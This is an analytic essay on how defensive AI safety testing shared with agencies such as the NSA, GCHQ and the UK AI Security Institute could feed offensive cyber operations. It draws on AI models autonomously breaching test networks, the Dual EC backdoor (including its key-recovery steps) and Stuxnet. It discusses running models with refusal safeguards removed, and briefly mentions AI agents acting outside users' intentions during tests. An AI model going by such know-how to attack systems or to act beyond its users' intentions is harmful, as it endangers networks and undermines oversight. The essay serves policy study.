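# Security agencies and the offensive use of defensive AI safety work

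## What safety testers and security agencies share, and how it could be used for attack

Defensive AI safety work covers testing, research and tools that aim to find or reduce the harm AI systems can do, including through misuse. AI companies do much of it, and several governments have set up institutes to do more. When the harm is hacking or weapons, the testers often work with security agencies, because those agencies know how real attackers operate and keep much of that knowledge secret. Some of these agencies also break into foreign networks themselves, to spy and occasionally to disrupt or destroy. People therefore disagree about whether defensive work ends up adding to offensive capability, meaning the ability to break into, spy on, disrupt or destroy an opponent's systems, or to make weapons.

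A recent test shows how similar defensive safety testing and attack can be. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set three OpenAI models to break into Zero Energy, a simulated network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two newest models succeeded in every completed run with no human help, although the builders had planted no weak route for them to find. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, while its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

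Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the test's limits. No defenders were monitoring the network and responding to attacks, so the test didn't show whether the models could avoid detection on a live network. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, roughly what an intruder with a foothold would have. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards (refusal training and filters) that OpenAI applies to the public versions.

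Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had reviewed the design of the range, treated the result as a warning and published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) the same day. The result also shows defenders what to fix. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the agency's advice to IT teams as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours, and any route through a test network that followed standard defensive practice may also be open in real networks. An attacker can learn from the same result that a model can do the job, which models succeeded and which failed, and what a run costs, before spending anything on trials.

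### Terms

A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the software's maker, for which no patch exists. An exploit is working code or a method that uses a flaw to gain access or cause damage. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered flaws, and exploiting one takes skilled people much time. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026 and withheld from general release, made exploitation less dependent on skilled people because it could exploit flaws on its own as well as find them.

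Elicitation means using prompts, tools and software to bring out a model's full ability in a test, and it can change the score a lot. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, models could use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and its performance was still improving at the token limit. Without good elicitation, a tester may wrongly report that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but the prompts, tools and software that prevent this mistake are also much of what an attacker would need to get the same results from the same model.

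Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, so it depends on who the people are. AISI estimated that The Last Ones would take humans 20 hours. A model that can finish it gives a gang with no skilled hackers a new ability, but mostly saves time and money for an agency that employs hundreds of skilled hackers.

Transfer is the passing of a finding, tool, model access or expertise from defensive work into offensive use. It need not be deliberate.

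### The agencies and institutes

- The National Security Agency (NSA) has an offensive mission: it intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign computers for intelligence. It also protects the US government's most sensitive networks.
- US Cyber Command, the military command that attacks opponents' networks and defends the armed forces' own, has an offensive mission too. It shares a campus at Fort Meade with the NSA, as Breaking Defense (2026) notes.
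- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian agencies and the operators of power, water and hospitals to defend themselves. It has no offensive mission.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, tests AI models and has no offensive mission. It is the renamed US AI Safety Institute, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, notes, and by October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was using a newer name still, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).
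- The UK AI Security Institute tests models and does research for the British government, and has no offensive mission.
- GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, has an offensive mission, which it carries out partly with the Ministry of Defence. The NCSC is part of it, as Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, points out.

The United States formalized the ties between testers and agencies in 2026. Under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026), the NSA director decides which models count as covered frontier models, meaning those that pass a classified threshold of hacking ability. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order refers to assessing "advanced cyber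 capabilities" without specifying whether they are defensive or offensive, and the Congressional Research Service reads the phrase as covering both kinds of operation. In August, a top NSA official said the agency wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

### What can cross over

The most concrete thing to pass on is a finding, meaning a particular flaw in a particular product. Tests on invented networks may not produce findings that matter elsewhere, but some evaluators now use real products. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from the private testing company Irregular, describes a suite in which models search for zero-days in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither solved any in the top "elite" class. An attacker who obtains such a finding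 gains a possible way into every system that runs the product until the flaw is fixed.

A patch can undo this kind of transfer because it closes the flaw to everyone, but only once it is installed. Just Security puts the usual lag between release and installation at weeks to months, and a patch can't recover data that an intruder copied in the meantime. Makers are working faster. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, according to NCSC chief executive Richard Horne, the project behind Linux, the operating system on many servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Patching also depends on someone telling the maker about the flaw. The US government decides whether to do so through its vulnerabilities equities process (VEP).

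Tools, meaning test software and elicitation methods, give an attacker a reusable process rather than a single way in. The process still works after any one flaw is patched, and it often improves when someone uses a newer model. AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes the model's results on a benchmark that gives a model a flaw and measures whether it can develop a complete exploit. A setup that distinguishes working exploits from broken ones is useful to anyone who writes exploits.

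Criminals already use tools of this sort. In November the NCSC said that attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents run an attack. Its makers had designed it for red teaming, in which testers attack an organisation's systems to find weak spots. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that the tools offered the typical attacker no new capability, though they did change the speed, scale, persistence and cost of attacks. Nobody can recall software once others have copied it, and a method is even harder to contain because a colleague can pass it on in a sentence.

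Access means use of the model itself, sometimes with safeguards reduced. It is the broadest of the four things shared because the holder can use the model against any target. Safeguards make a large difference to what the holder can do. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help. A tester measuring the model's ability needs a version that complies, because otherwise the test measures refusals instead. Early access also gives the holder a head start, and the NSA has reportedly already used Claude Mythos.

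A company that runs the model on its own servers can log what users do with it and cut them off. It loses much of that control if an agency holds a copy on a classified network. In either case, it cannot take back exploits that the model has already written. Contract terms might help. The executive order makes early access subject to requirements on confidentiality and "use", but outsiders cannot judge how strict these are. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had finalised the testing framework in August without releasing it. The framework was still unpublished when Conner wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) in mid-October.

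Staff know things that are never written down, such as which prompts work, which promising results were flukes and where an attack tends to stall. If they take a new job or a secondment in an offensive unit, they can bring that knowledge with them even if no files are shared. Secrecy agreements may slow this process, but they can't make people forget what they know. There is little public evidence on this route. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a presidential memo of June 2026 told the FBI and the office that coordinates US intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies. In October Reuters relayed a report of plans to move three senior officials from the US testing centre to the White House, and in November *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) described concerns about the centre's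 independence. Those moves bear on political control of testing and do not transfer staff into espionage or attack work.

### The main positions

Critics of the partnerships point to the agencies' incentives. An agency with both offensive and defensive missions can use the information it receives for either, and classification keeps outsiders from checking which it chose. If it doesn't disclose a software flaw, every civilian who runs that software stays exposed. According to Just Security, China and Russia are likely to fear that the United States or its allies will use restricted models in operations against them, which would lead Chinese AI companies to race harder.

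Defenders of offensive use argue that spying on hostile powers is legitimate and often protects people. An agency that has broken into a hacking group's servers can warn the intended victims or shut the servers down. On this view, a government that used the best models only to write patches would leave its citizens less safe. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls for the United States to speed up AI offence along with defence and to sustain "cyber overmatch". The company is a large defence contractor that stands to sell some of that work, which is a reason to treat its urgency with caution but doesn't show that its argument is wrong.

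There is a strong case that the partnerships matter little for published benchmarks and models on general sale, because agencies would obtain these anyway. They employ expert hackers and can buy commercial models. Just Security also observes that holding a model back from the public only gains time, since Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months. The case is much weaker for a version without safeguards, weeks before release, which only the developer can supply.

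These camps often talk past each other because they are answering different questions: whether transfer happens, whether it adds anything, and whether it is bad. The first is a question of fact, but much of the record is secret, so the lack of a public case proves little. The second requires comparing what the agency gained with what it would have had otherwise, how soon and at what price. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the audit office of the US Congress, found no widely accepted criteria for assessing either the offensive or the defensive capabilities of generative AI, so even how to measure them is unsettled. The third depends on the target, the law and the harm to bystanders, and a person can believe that a transfer happened and mattered and still approve of it.

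The NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, reviewed the Zero Energy range, so an organisation with an offensive mission has some knowledge of its design. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone there has used that knowledge offensively. If they have, the gain is probably small, because AISI published the main results and GCHQ has people who could build their own range. A working copy of GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards would be worth much more to GCHQ.

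## The NSA's two missions: breaking codes and protecting systems

Anything a partner shares with the defenders at the NSA or GCHQ goes to an organisation that also employs hackers. More is public about how the NSA has handled this than about how GCHQ has, largely because of leaks.

President Truman created the NSA in 1952 to take over code-breaking work that the armed forces had built up during the Second World War. The agency also made the codes that protected the US government's own messages. Both jobs need the same mathematicians, because designing a good cipher requires knowing how ciphers fail. During the Cold War the two missions seldom conflicted. Clarke, Morell and colleagues explain in *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013) that the Soviet bloc's communications ran largely on separate systems. The NSA could therefore keep quiet about a weakness in a Soviet cipher machine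 without exposing Americans. Today armies, terrorists and households use the same phones, operating systems and routers, so a flaw the NSA uses to spy on a foreign ministry may also give foreign spies access to an American hospital.

From 2000 the NSA ran the two missions as separate directorates. The Signals Intelligence Directorate intercepted communications and broke into foreign networks, while the Information Assurance Directorate protected military and government systems. The NSA's director took on a third mission in 2010 by also becoming commander of the new US Cyber Command, an arrangement known as the dual hat. When NSA staff find a flaw in a popular router, the director has reasons to get it fixed, to spy through it and to save it for a war.

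### Dual_EC_DRBG

The clearest known case of the NSA's defensive role serving its offensive one is a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC. Encryption software needs random numbers to make secret keys. A generator starts with a little true randomness, stores it as a secret number called the state, and uses it to produce a long stream of output. Software sends some of that output in the open, for instance when a web server starts an encrypted connection, and uses other parts to make keys, so the system is safe only if nobody can work out the state from the output.

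Dual EC uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Multiplying a point by a whole number n means adding n copies of it together. A computer can do this quickly even when n is enormous, but nobody has published a practical way to work out n from P and nP at the sizes the standard uses. Write x(A) for the first coordinate of a point A. If the current state is s₁, the generator computes:

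- the output, r₁ = x(s₁Q), without its first 16 bits
- the next state, s₂ = x(s₁P)

Without further information, r₁ doesn't help anyone to find s₂. But suppose someone knows a number e for which P = eQ. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, set out the attack, which the Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson had made public in 2007:

1. The attacker sees one block of output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. For the right one, the curve's equation gives back the point R = s₁Q (or its mirror image, which works equally well).
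2. The attacker multiplies R by e. Since eR = e(s₁Q) = s₁(eQ) = s₁P, the result is the very point from which the generator takes its next state.
3. The first coordinate of that point is s₂. The attacker can now compute all the output that follows, including the secret keys, and can use the next visible output to check which of the 65,536 guesses was right.

Whoever creates the points P and Q can easily know e. They pick a secret number k, publish Q = kP, and compute e as the inverse of k in the curve's arithmetic. Anyone else would have to find e by solving a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

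Bernstein and colleagues describe a test of the attack that they and other researchers ran on real encryption software. The researchers didn't have the original e, so they substituted their own points, whose e they knew. With 16 processors, they broke a connection made by one version of BSAFE, a software library sold by RSA Security, in under three seconds. Breaking a connection made by Microsoft's library took up to about three hours.

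### How it entered and left the standard

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, publishes the encryption standards that federal agencies follow and many companies adopt. The law requires NIST to consult the NSA on these standards. NIST had reason to trust the agency, which had helped strengthen DES, the encryption standard of the 1970s. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

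Dual EC appeared in a draft American standard in June 2004. John Kelsey of NIST, later one of two authors named on NIST's version, wrote in his notes that the mathematics was at "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from others, including "the NSA guys". That October he asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, where the point Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. He wrote that Q could instead have come from an open procedure of the kind used for other standard points, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

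NIST published the standard containing Dual EC in June 2006, although academics had already shown that the generator's output was noticeably biased. The document told users how to make their own points P and Q but advised them not to, and only products that used the NSA's points could get government certification. American delegates had also objected to an entire international draft on random numbers and supplied a 153-page replacement that contained Dual EC. The International Organization for Standardization adopted the replacement in 2005.

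After Shumow and Ferguson's talk in August 2007, the security writer Bruce Schneier urged people not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST kept it, saying it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers. In September 2013 newspapers reported on classified documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, and NIST immediately advised against using the generator. In April 2014 NIST (2014) dropped it from a draft revision, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. The final revision followed in 2015.

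### What is documented and what is inferred

The emails and the participants' later statements show that the NSA supplied Dual EC and its points, and that it blocked discussion of an open way to choose Q. Richard George, technical director of the Information Assurance Directorate from 2003 to 2011, said in a 2014 talk that he had asked for the generator to go into the standard, so the request came from the defensive side of the agency. He said the NSA wanted it for its own use and expected nobody else to adopt something so slow. It is also mathematically certain that whoever made Q in the way Johnson described could have kept e.

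Some of the evidence comes from press accounts of documents and deals that the public hasn't seen in full. The New York Times wrote that NSA memos "appear to confirm" that the agency engineered the weakness. It also wrote that the agency privately called its campaign for the international standard "a challenge in finesse". Reuters reported that the NSA paid RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in BSAFE. RSA denied that it had knowingly put a flawed generator into its products.

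The claim that the NSA kept e and used it to read people's traffic is an inference, since nobody outside the agency has published e or produced a message that the agency decrypted with it. *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II*, a post on a mathematics blog, reports that the NSA refused to cooperate when NIST investigated how the points were chosen. Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, later called the failure to drop the generator "regrettable", which is an apology for what the agency did after outsiders found the problem, not for creating it. The cryptographer Matthew Green replied on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2015) that Dual EC very likely contains an NSA back door.

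Bernstein and colleagues point to a March 2007 revision as a further clue. In the 2006 version, software could mix in extra data between outputs, which often broke the attack. The revision added a step that made the attack work again. The step's official purpose was to protect earlier output if someone stole the generator's internal state, but a simpler and faster change would have done that without repairing the back door.

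A deliberate back door explains this better than George's account does. If the NSA only wanted a generator for its own use, it had no need to stop Johnson from discussing a safer Q or to pay a company to ship Dual EC to customers. How much intelligence the agency gained is unknown. The case differs from most of what AI testers worry about, because the NSA seems to have planted a weakness through its advice, whereas a tester who shares a finding reveals one that already exists. The case is therefore better evidence about whether to trust an intelligence agency to set standards than about what happens to shared findings.

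### "Nobody but us"

NSA officials have long used a rule of thumb called NOBUS to reconcile the two missions. Under this rule, the agency may leave a weakness in place if "nobody but us" can use it. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director from 1999 to 2005, explained it to the Washington Post in 2013 with the example of a weakness that takes a basement full of supercomputers to exploit. If no opponent has that much computing power, leaving the weakness in place puts Americans at little risk.

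Dual EC fits the idea unusually well. Two employees of the company Certicom had spotted the possible back door by January 2005, and Microsoft's researchers found it separately, but none of them could use it without e. However, an attacker who can't find e for the existing Q can replace Q with a new one in a product that has the generator built in. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, a large maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. The firewalls used Dual EC with a Q that Juniper had chosen, and researchers who reverse-engineered the software found that someone had swapped in a different Q in 2012. Whoever did it didn't need the NSA's secret and could probably read traffic that Juniper's customers believed to be private.

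Ordinary software flaws offer much less protection, because they have no secret key. Anyone who finds the flaw can use it, and anyone who steals the exploit can use it sooner, as happened with EternalBlue, an NSA tool for breaking into Windows that leaked in 2017. Clarke and colleagues add that flaws in shared software can't be fixed secretly. When the military ran its own equipment, commanders could secretly order their staff to fix a weakness at home while the agency kept exploiting it abroad. Civilian systems have thousands of owners, and a warning that reaches all of them will usually reach opponents too, so the NSA has to choose between using a flaw and protecting people from it.

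### Whether to split the agency

After the Snowden leaks, President Obama appointed Clarke and four colleagues to a review group. In December 2013 the group recommended that the NSA become purely a foreign intelligence agency, that its defensive arm, Information Assurance, move to a new agency in the Defense Department, and that different people lead the NSA and Cyber Command. The group would have preferred to move Information Assurance to the Department of Homeland Security but expected Congress to resist.

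The group's main reason was a conflict of interest, since staff who have found a way into a system may be reluctant to have it patched. The group also thought that a merged agency would favour attack even if everyone in it acted in good faith, because a successful break-in gives senior managers fresh intelligence to read, while successful defence means that nothing happens. It added that companies and academics would share less with defenders they didn't trust. The group accepted that people learn from doing both jobs, and said that the two sides must keep sharing after a split.

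Congress made the NSA director's appointment subject to Senate confirmation, but the White House kept the dual hat. The NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, complained that the agency had built "walls of granite" between its attackers and defenders (Fortune, 2016). His reorganisation, NSA21, merged the offensive and defensive directorates into a single Directorate of Operations. Volz (2016) noted in *Security Agency merging offensive, defensive hacking operations* that this went against the review group's advice. Just Security's *When the NSA Merges Its Offense and Defense, Encryption Loses* asked how an organisation that spends heavily on breaking encryption could be relied on to help build it.

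In 2019 the NSA gave defence its own leadership again by creating a Cybersecurity Directorate. The directorate works on both intelligence collection and cyberdefence, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, so the old separation did not return. Supporters say combining the two is a strength because people who break into networks know which weaknesses matter and spies can see what foreign hackers are preparing.

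The best public example of the NSA protecting systems came in January 2020, when it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in Windows, CVE-2020-0601, and for the first time let the company credit it publicly. Windows uses certificates to check who made a program or runs a website. In certificates based on elliptic curves, the public key is a point Q that the owner makes by multiplying a standard point G by a secret number. Windows checked that a certificate carried a trusted Q but did not properly check that it used the standard G. An attacker could therefore substitute a different starting point and sign malicious software as if a trusted company had written it. The simplest choice was Q itself, which makes the secret number 1. As with Dual EC, whoever chooses one of the points can know the number that links them.

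The NSA disclosed the flaw even though it would have been valuable to spies. Outsiders published working exploits within days of the patch, so keeping the flaw secret would have meant risking that someone else would find it. But the Pentagon also ran Windows 10, which gave the agency a strong interest of its own in a fix, and a single disclosure that the agency chose to publicise can't show how many other flaws it kept secret. The example also doesn't show that one agency must do both jobs. If defenders benefit from attackers' knowledge, a separate defensive body could receive it, as the review group proposed. In practice, though, spies might not hand over their best findings to an outside body unless a common boss told them to.

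### The AI centre and the 2026 reorganisation

The NSA extended the combined model to AI in September 2023, when its director, General Paul Nakasone, announced the AI Security Center. The Record's *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says* quotes him as saying that the centre would be a focal point for "leveraging foreign intelligence insights" as well as for guidance on secure AI. The agency has since renamed it, and the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* promises to bring "a hacker mindset to defense" and invites companies and universities to work with it. In October 2026, the centre did plainly defensive work when it joined CAISSI and CISA in publishing advice on handling AI agents that act outside their users' intentions during tests (NSA, 2026).

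Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reports from unnamed sources that the agency is reorganising again, replacing its directorates with centres for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's elite hacking group, is expected to go under global intelligence. The hackers and the cybersecurity staff would then have different chiefs, but both would still answer to General Joshua Rudd, who also commands Cyber Command. Matishak's sources didn't know what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the NSA's office for working with companies, which houses the AI centre. Current and former officials told him that NSA21 had failed and left bureaucratic confusion. Their complaint is about management and doesn't settle whether the merger moved more knowledge from defence to attack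 or the other way.

Nakasone, who led both the NSA and Cyber Command until 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's board, called the new plan to overhaul the NSA "probably necessary" (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*).

### Britain's version

Britain also keeps both missions in one organisation but gives the defenders a more distinct identity. In 2016 the government combined GCHQ's long-standing information-security arm with other bodies to form the NCSC. The centre has its own chief executive and public offices in London, so companies can deal with it without going to an intelligence site. Britain has no exact equivalent of the dual hat either. The National Cyber Force, which GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence run together to carry out attacks, has its own commander.

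The defenders also have a formal say over whether GCHQ discloses flaws. According to the procedure GCHQ published in 2018, the NCSC's chief executive chairs the committee that oversees those decisions. That gives defence more weight than if the hackers ran the process, but the chief executive still reports to the director of GCHQ, and outsiders can't see how often the defenders win. Germany and France put their national cyber-defence agencies outside their foreign intelligence services, so a full split is workable for a large country.

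AISI belongs to a civilian ministry, not to GCHQ. Its findings reach GCHQ's intelligence staff only if someone passes them on, but that would take few steps because AISI works closely with the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ.

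## Stuxnet and the security test of Siemens controllers in Idaho

In 2008 the German engineering company Siemens sent one of its industrial control systems to a US government laboratory for a security test. The following year a computer worm called Stuxnet was damaging centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that used Siemens controllers. Most outside experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. The suspicion is that testers found weaknesses in Siemens's product and that attackers then used them. This is closer than the Dual EC case to what an AI company risks when it lets government testers examine a model.

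### What Stuxnet did

Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning uranium gas at very high speed. Iran's plant at Natanz had thousands of them, linked in groups called cascades. Controllers, which are small industrial computers, operated the valves and motors.

Stuxnet copied itself from one Windows computer to another until it reached the machines that programmed the controllers. It used four zero-days, according to the *Primary Stuxnet Advisory* from ICS-CERT, the US government team that handles attacks on industrial systems. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2010) describes its final goal as changing the controllers' programs and hiding the changes from the operators. It made these changes only where it found equipment arranged as in a centrifuge plant.

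Ralph Langner, a German security consultant whose team studied the code for three years, concluded that Stuxnet was two attacks on the same target. An early version closed valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges, while later versions changed how fast they spun. Both attacks showed operators recorded readings from normal operation, so the operators had no reason to shut the plant down.

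The usual estimate is that Stuxnet damaged about 1,000 centrifuges, though President Ahmadinejad admitted to "minor problems". Broad, Markoff and Sanger (2011) reported in the New York Times article *Israel Tests on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay* that inspectors visiting in late 2009 found that Iran had taken exactly 984 machines, or six cascades of 164, out of service. Part of the worm's code appeared to send commands to the same number of linked machines. Even so, the Institute for Science and International Security, a private group in Washington, called Stuxnet only the likely cause. Iran's centrifuges were a crude design and often failed without sabotage.

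Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear programme vary more. Meir Dagan, the retiring head of Israel's Mossad, said in January 2011 that technical difficulties could delay an Iranian bomb until 2015. Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, also spoke of a setback of several years but attributed it to sanctions. Langner later estimated that Stuxnet cost Iran about two years. The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in a 2013 article that the disruption was small and temporary, and that cyberattacks add only slightly to what strong states can do to weak ones. Sanctions, sabotage and unreliable machines all slowed the programme, so nobody can say with confidence how much of the delay Stuxnet caused.

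### The test and the allegation

The Energy Department's Idaho National Laboratory carried out the Siemens test, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sponsored under a programme to protect American infrastructure. Marty Edwards of the laboratory and Todd Stauffer of Siemens presented the plan at a users' conference in Chicago in July 2008. Their slides, *Control System Security Assessments* (Edwards and Stauffer, 2008), describe a test of PCS 7, a set of servers, workstations and controllers for running industrial plants. Siemens had asked for the test because it wanted to check and improve its security design, have its staff learn from the government's testers, and help customers meet new regulations.

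Siemens also wanted to draw on the laboratory's experience with Aurora. In that 2007 experiment, scientists hacked the controls of a large diesel generator and made it destroy itself (Los Angeles Times, *Idaho lab concentrates on cyber-security*, 2011).

In January 2011, Broad and colleagues reported that the Siemens test had given the laboratory a chance to find "well-hidden holes" that Stuxnet exploited a year later. They didn't report that anyone had passed the findings to the worm's makers. Siemens told them the test was part of routine efforts to secure its products. The laboratory said it had many such partnerships and that the Chicago presentation described no specific flaws an attacker could exploit. It declined to comment on its classified missions.

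Others repeated the claim in a stronger form. Within two days, Mikko Hyppönen of the security company F-Secure wrote in *New Info on Stuxnet* that the Times claimed the laboratory had used its testing to find vulnerabilities for the attack.

The laboratory was right that the test was one of many. DHS (2009) published common weaknesses found in 15 assessments by the same programme between 2004 and 2008. Edwards, who led the laboratory's cybersecurity work by 2011, also denied outright that anyone had used its research to create Stuxnet. He was well placed to know what the testers had found, but he had an obvious interest in denying the story. He may also not have known where the findings went. In NPR's *Stuxnet Raises 'Blowback' Risk In Cyberwar*, a former intelligence official said that work on such a weapon would probably be so secret that people at DHS wouldn't know about it.

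### Did the test help the attackers?

For the test to have mattered, three things must be true:

- The test came early enough to influence the worm.
- The planners couldn't easily have learned the same things elsewhere.
- The findings reached the planners.

The timing looked suspicious in 2011 because the oldest version of Stuxnet then known dated from June 2009. Broad and colleagues traced the project's political origins to the last months of the Bush administration, just after the Idaho test. The security company Symantec later identified an older version, which McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues describe in *Stuxnet 0.5*. *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, by the journalist Kim Zetter, adds more of the early history. The table combines their dates with the schedule that Edwards and Stauffer presented.

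| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2005 | Someone registers the internet addresses of Stuxnet's control servers |
| Early 2006 | A sabotage test in the United States shows that the method can work, and President Bush authorises the operation |
| Autumn 2007 | A Dutch mole installs Stuxnet on machines in Iran |
| November 2007 | Someone submits a copy to a public malware-scanning service |
| July to September 2008 | Idaho's scheduled testing of PCS 7 |
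| November 2008 | Scheduled delivery of the final report to Siemens |
| June 2009 | Stuxnet's makers compile the next known version |

The 2008 test therefore can't have contributed to the first version, which already included the valve attack and the false readings. The planners also didn't need Aurora to convince them that software could break machinery, since their own sabotage test came a year earlier.

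The 2009 version could have drawn on the laboratory's findings, because its makers compiled it seven months after the laboratory's report was due. Symantec's researchers list eight flaws that the various versions used, six in Microsoft's software and two in Siemens'. The 2007 version already used one of the Siemens flaws. The other, a default password, appeared only from 2009. Edwards had told the Chicago audience that assessments of control systems kept finding default passwords, some of which users couldn't change, so the use of one in Stuxnet is poor evidence of a leak from Idaho.

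There are also other explanations for the new version. McDonald and colleagues think the change of method suggests the valve attack hadn't fully achieved its makers' goals. CISAC's *Stuxnet*, a Stanford University report of a talk by Zetter, notes that Iran sped up enrichment in 2008, which raised fears that it could have enough uranium for a bomb by 2010.

Earlier laboratory work could have influenced the first version of Stuxnet. Automation World lists Siemens among the vendors whose products the Energy Department's own test programme had assessed, but does not name the product. Idaho National Laboratory's *Common Cyber Security Vulnerabilities Observed in Control System Assessments* (2008) covers 16 assessments under that programme from 2003 through 2007, so the Siemens assessment may well have come before the worm reached Iran. However, the Times' allegation concerned the 2008 test, and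 no public evidence connects the earlier assessment to Stuxnet.

The second condition, that the planners had no other source, looks false for the controllers. Broad and colleagues themselves called the controllers' vulnerability "an open secret", and Edwards said the industry had known about the design flaws for years. DHS and the laboratory were publishing general lists of such weaknesses at the time. The control-system specialist Dale Peterson (2019), in *Gentlemen Do Not Read Each Others’ Mail*, explains that the controllers didn't check who was sending them a program, so an attacker who reached them didn't need to find another flaw. He put the price of a small representative system at $100,000 or more, which a government could easily afford.

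The planners had a much harder time learning about Natanz itself. They needed to know how Iran had arranged its cascades and how its centrifuges would respond to changes in pressure or speed, which a security test of PCS 7 in Idaho could not have shown them. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes Langner's view that more than half of the development cost went into hiding the attack, which included building a working mock-up of the centrifuges. Broad and colleagues' sources said Israel tested the worm on similar machines at Dimona, its nuclear site in the Negev desert.

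The findings could have reached Stuxnet's planners, but there is no public evidence that they did, and a possible route is only weak evidence that anyone used it. Redmond Magazine's *Stuxnet Reportedly Sourced* (2012) summarises David Sanger's later account, based on unnamed officials, that the NSA developed the worm with Israel's Unit 8200 under the code name Olympic Games. The Idaho laboratory also does classified work for the US government. Another Energy Department laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, had received centrifuges that Libya gave up, and nuclear experts told the Times that a secret plant for studying such machines may have helped test Stuxnet.

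On this evidence, the Idaho test did not make Stuxnet possible, and at most saved the planners some work on the 2009 version. Equipment and staff may have been more useful to them than the test's findings. Peterson points out that vendors donated equipment to the American test bed for control systems, and a government can use such equipment to develop attacks as well as defences. Engineers who had tested Siemens systems could also have advised an offensive team. He offers no evidence that either happened in this case.

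The Siemens test probably added little because the product was on sale and its weaknesses were widely known, neither of which is true of an unreleased AI model without its safeguards.

### What it cost defenders

Stuxnet relied on Windows flaws that its makers didn't report to Microsoft. The US government now uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to report such flaws to vendors.

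The worm also escaped. In Sanger's account, a programming error let it spread to an engineer's laptop and from there to the outside world, where researchers noticed it in 2010. Its makers had also accepted a higher risk of escape to improve their chance of reaching the target. McDonald and colleagues found that the 2007 version spread only through infected Siemens project files, while later versions had many more ways to spread. Joel Brenner, a former inspector general of the NSA, wrote that using Stuxnet would have fitted US policy but not earlier US practice, which was to avoid operations likely to damage bystanders.

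The worm infected computers in India, Indonesia and elsewhere, but it did little harm there because it attacked only centrifuge plants. Defenders worried more that others would imitate it. Gjelten (2011) reported Langner's warning that anyone with the motivation or money could now take the code apart online, although they would have to revise it to attack a different target. Michael Assante, who had worked on Aurora, called the worm "a blueprint". Neuman (2012) found no evidence that Iran had turned Stuxnet on the United States. Anyone trying to copy its effects would still have had to learn how the new target worked.

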